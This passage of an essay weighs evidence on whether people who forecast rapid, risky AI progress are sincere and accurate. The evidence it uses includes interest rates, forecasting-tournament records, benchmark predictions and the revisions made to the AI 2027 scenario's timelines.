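| The leaders | If every rival agreed to a stop that outsiders could verify | If a costly precaution would bring no publicity |
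|---|---|---|
| Don't believe the warnings | They look for reasons to refuse | They skip it |
| Put profit first | They accept only if the deal protects their lead | They skip it unless they could face a lawsuit |
| Believe the warnings but fear rivals | They accept | They take it unless it would cost them the race |

The forecasts of AI company leaders provide weak evidence that they are sincere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that the leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He writes that you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they predicted for six months' time would take between six and 18 months. A threefold delay is still a significant error, and individual leaders have missed by more. *2025 in AI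 predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. But we might expect larger errors if the leaders had simply been saying whatever would attract investment.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland report in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that some company researchers they respect predict, both publicly and privately, that AI research will soon be automated. The private predictions make it less likely that the researchers are only saying this for the public. However, researchers might also adjust what they say in private when talking to a well-known forecaster, and they can sincerely expect rapid progress without believing that it is dangerous.

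### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, and most have no reputation among rationalists to protect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or threatens human survival.

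If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be then. They want to borrow and spend, and lenders can charge more. If people expect to be dead in 20 years, they also prefer to spend now, and nobody will lend without a high return. Either expectation should therefore raise long-term rates. A standard simplified formula combines the two:

real interest rate = ρ + h + γ × g

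Here *ρ* measures people's ordinary impatience, *h* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent, *γ* at 1, expected growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 16 percent if people expect 15 percent growth instead, and to 8 percent if they still expect 2 percent growth but give extinction a 5 percent chance each year.

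Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, far below these levels. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues drew two possible conclusions: either markets combine information well and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come.

A low interest rate is stronger evidence against a confident belief than against a moderate one. Suppose investors think a dollar repaid in 30 years may be worthless to them because they might be dead or too rich to care. The table shows how much this belief would add to a 30-year interest rate.

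| Probability that the dollar is worthless | Addition to the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If every investor saw the same chance of that happening within 30 years, interest rates would rise by about a third of a percentage point. We could hardly tell that rise from the effects of inflation fears or government borrowing.

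Economists have also questioned the mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If growth brings more of the goods we already have, an extra dollar is worth less to people. But if AI produces something new, such as a treatment that adds decades to people's lives, a dollar might buy more happiness in the future than it can now, and people might save for it. People who fear that AI will take their jobs also have a reason to save. Both kinds of saving would lower interest rates, so rates could stay low even if investors expected great changes.

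Maresca's model implies the opposite. When wealth determines who gets the income from AI, lenders want a large return for parting with money before AI arrives. He finds that this raises interest rates substantially, even under moderate assumptions. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence against near-term transformative AI than Chow and colleagues thought. The strength of the test therefore depends on how people expect AI to change what money can buy and who will have it.

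Markets might also fail to correct mispriced interest rates. A trader who expects explosive growth could borrow cheaply now and profit when rates rise. But lenders limit how much each person can borrow, and rates might not rise for years, after many traders had given up. Someone who expects extinction benefits only by spending the borrowed money, which many people who fear extinction would rather not do. High rates wouldn't be clear evidence that traders expect explosive growth or extinction either, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres would push rates up even if they expected only ordinary profits.

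If Chow and colleagues' first conclusion is right, investors with a financial reason to be accurate don't share the believers' timelines. This would support the social explanation a little, since the belief would be strongest among people who gain friends by holding it. But most investors may never have examined the arguments, in which case they are the isolated group. Interest rates are also weak evidence about takeoff speed, since someone who expects a hard takeoff in 2090 could still think a low 30-year rate today is correct.

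### Forecasting records by group

We can now check some of the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which believers and skeptics hardly persuaded each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened in AI. The first three outcomes are high scores on tests of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

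| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving, so the evidence is much weaker.

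The AI experts may also have done better because they were enthusiastic about their own subject, and expecting rapid progress happened to be right in AI. Climate experts also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

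The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual members of both did far better than educated members of the public but failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. We might expect believers in catastrophe to have forecast worse than the skeptics if they were poor judges who had adopted a fashionable fear, and better if they understood the world better. Neither happened, although a test of 38 questions on several subjects could easily miss a modest difference.

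A 2025 survey covered people closer to those the critics have in mind. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions of where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Most of them found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10 percent chance that the result would be extremely bad.

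| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

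If the signalling explanation is right, members of an alarmed community should exaggerate AI's progress. These forecasters overestimated it on one of four tests, underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right on the other. They also underestimated revenue by nearly half, although high revenue would have suited their view that AI is important. They did overestimate public concern, but this fits the isolation explanation better than signalling, because people whose friends talk constantly about AI can easily come to think everyone else is worried too.

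People in the survey who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The respondents were volunteers who follow AI closely, so believers who know less about AI might have done worse.

More conventional experts have continued to underestimate AI test scores. Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel of AI experts about a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert predicted the best system would solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent, matching the forecast for 2030.

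A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The rise from one problem to five is large as a percentage, but it is weaker evidence of general progress than the institute's comparison suggests. Still, forecasters have made the same error in other surveys and over many years. An earlier analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had also underestimated benchmark scores, but had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

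### Who moved their dates, and why

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario contained enough numbers that the group could check it later.

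The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was on schedule according to the project's original model, but it grew only two thirds as fast as on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

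Authors who grade their own forecasts can choose a flattering method. These authors could have reported 75 percent or more by averaging their individual predictions. Nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead, which gave the lower figure. Todd reports that a later assessment put actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario was still too fast by that measure, but he considers it one of the more accurate forecasts of recent years.

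Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) set out the history of their estimates to correct misunderstandings in the press. A few months later, they moved their dates earlier. They were estimating when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

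Most of their reasons were measurements. METR had published a revised measure and results for new models, and the forecasters now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle from three years to one, and said he did so because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, so in a simple extrapolation roughly a third of his shift is based on his impression of a single model.

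Their last reason was testimony from company researchers. They gave it little weight, but explained that if nobody at the companies had expected such an AI by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. If so, they can consistently count the testimony as evidence for it.

A forecaster who wanted only to please alarmed readers would have had little reason in 2025 to move his dates later. But rationalists admire people who change their minds in public, so revisions in either direction could also win approval. The match between the revisions and METR's data is better evidence that Kokotajlo and Lifland were responding to the facts.

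More skeptical forecasters also revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 with their answers nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the groups. Assuming that AI will outperform the great majority of professionals at desk work before 2100, the median superforecaster now expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

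The panel may still be adjusting too slowly. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours.

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best system had reached 94 percent by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though he became more accurate after he dropped it at the end of 2025. Choosing a halfway number is also hard to reconcile with exaggerating for an audience.

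### From test scores to takeoff speed

Someone can predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about a hard takeoff. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil thinks human-level AI is decades away, much further than Lifland does, but they could still predict the same scores. They disagree mainly about how relevant the tests are to paid work. In RE-Bench, for instance, an AI improves short, self-contained pieces of machine-learning code and quickly learns how well it did. Researchers at a lab work with millions of lines of code and may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was any good.

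METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to speed up, and society to change, if AI reached various hypothetical scores on tests of AI research. METR describes significant disagreement about what these scores imply. Two people can therefore agree on a score and update on it honestly, while only one of them comes to expect a takeoff.

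Suppose rapid progress on tests has a probability of 0.8 if a hard takeoff is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, since money and computing power can raise scores without a feedback loop. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so a skeptic who gives a hard takeoff a probability of 0.10 should raise it only to about 0.13 after seeing that progress. A forecaster who expected the high scores deserves more trust when predicting the next scores, but only slightly more when predicting a takeoff.

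The most relevant prediction in *AI 2027* was how much AI would speed up research on AI software, because a hard takeoff depends on that feedback, but it was also one of the least accurate. Its authors estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for early 2025, when the scenario starts. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the prediction scored poorly mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, and less because growth since then had been slow. The feedback was weaker than the scenario assumed, although revenue was higher.

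Effects on the wider economy have also been small. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and he reports no large effects on output or employment. This is not evidence against Yudkowsky's version of a hard takeoff, in which growth stays ordinary until the end.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, publish estimates of takeoff speed. When they graded the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Both are at or beyond the slow end of what counts as a hard takeoff, although the period they measure begins before AI has reached human level at everything. Later in 2026 they changed their model to include the time it takes to train a new system after each round of software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. In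 the same update, their expected dates moved slightly earlier.
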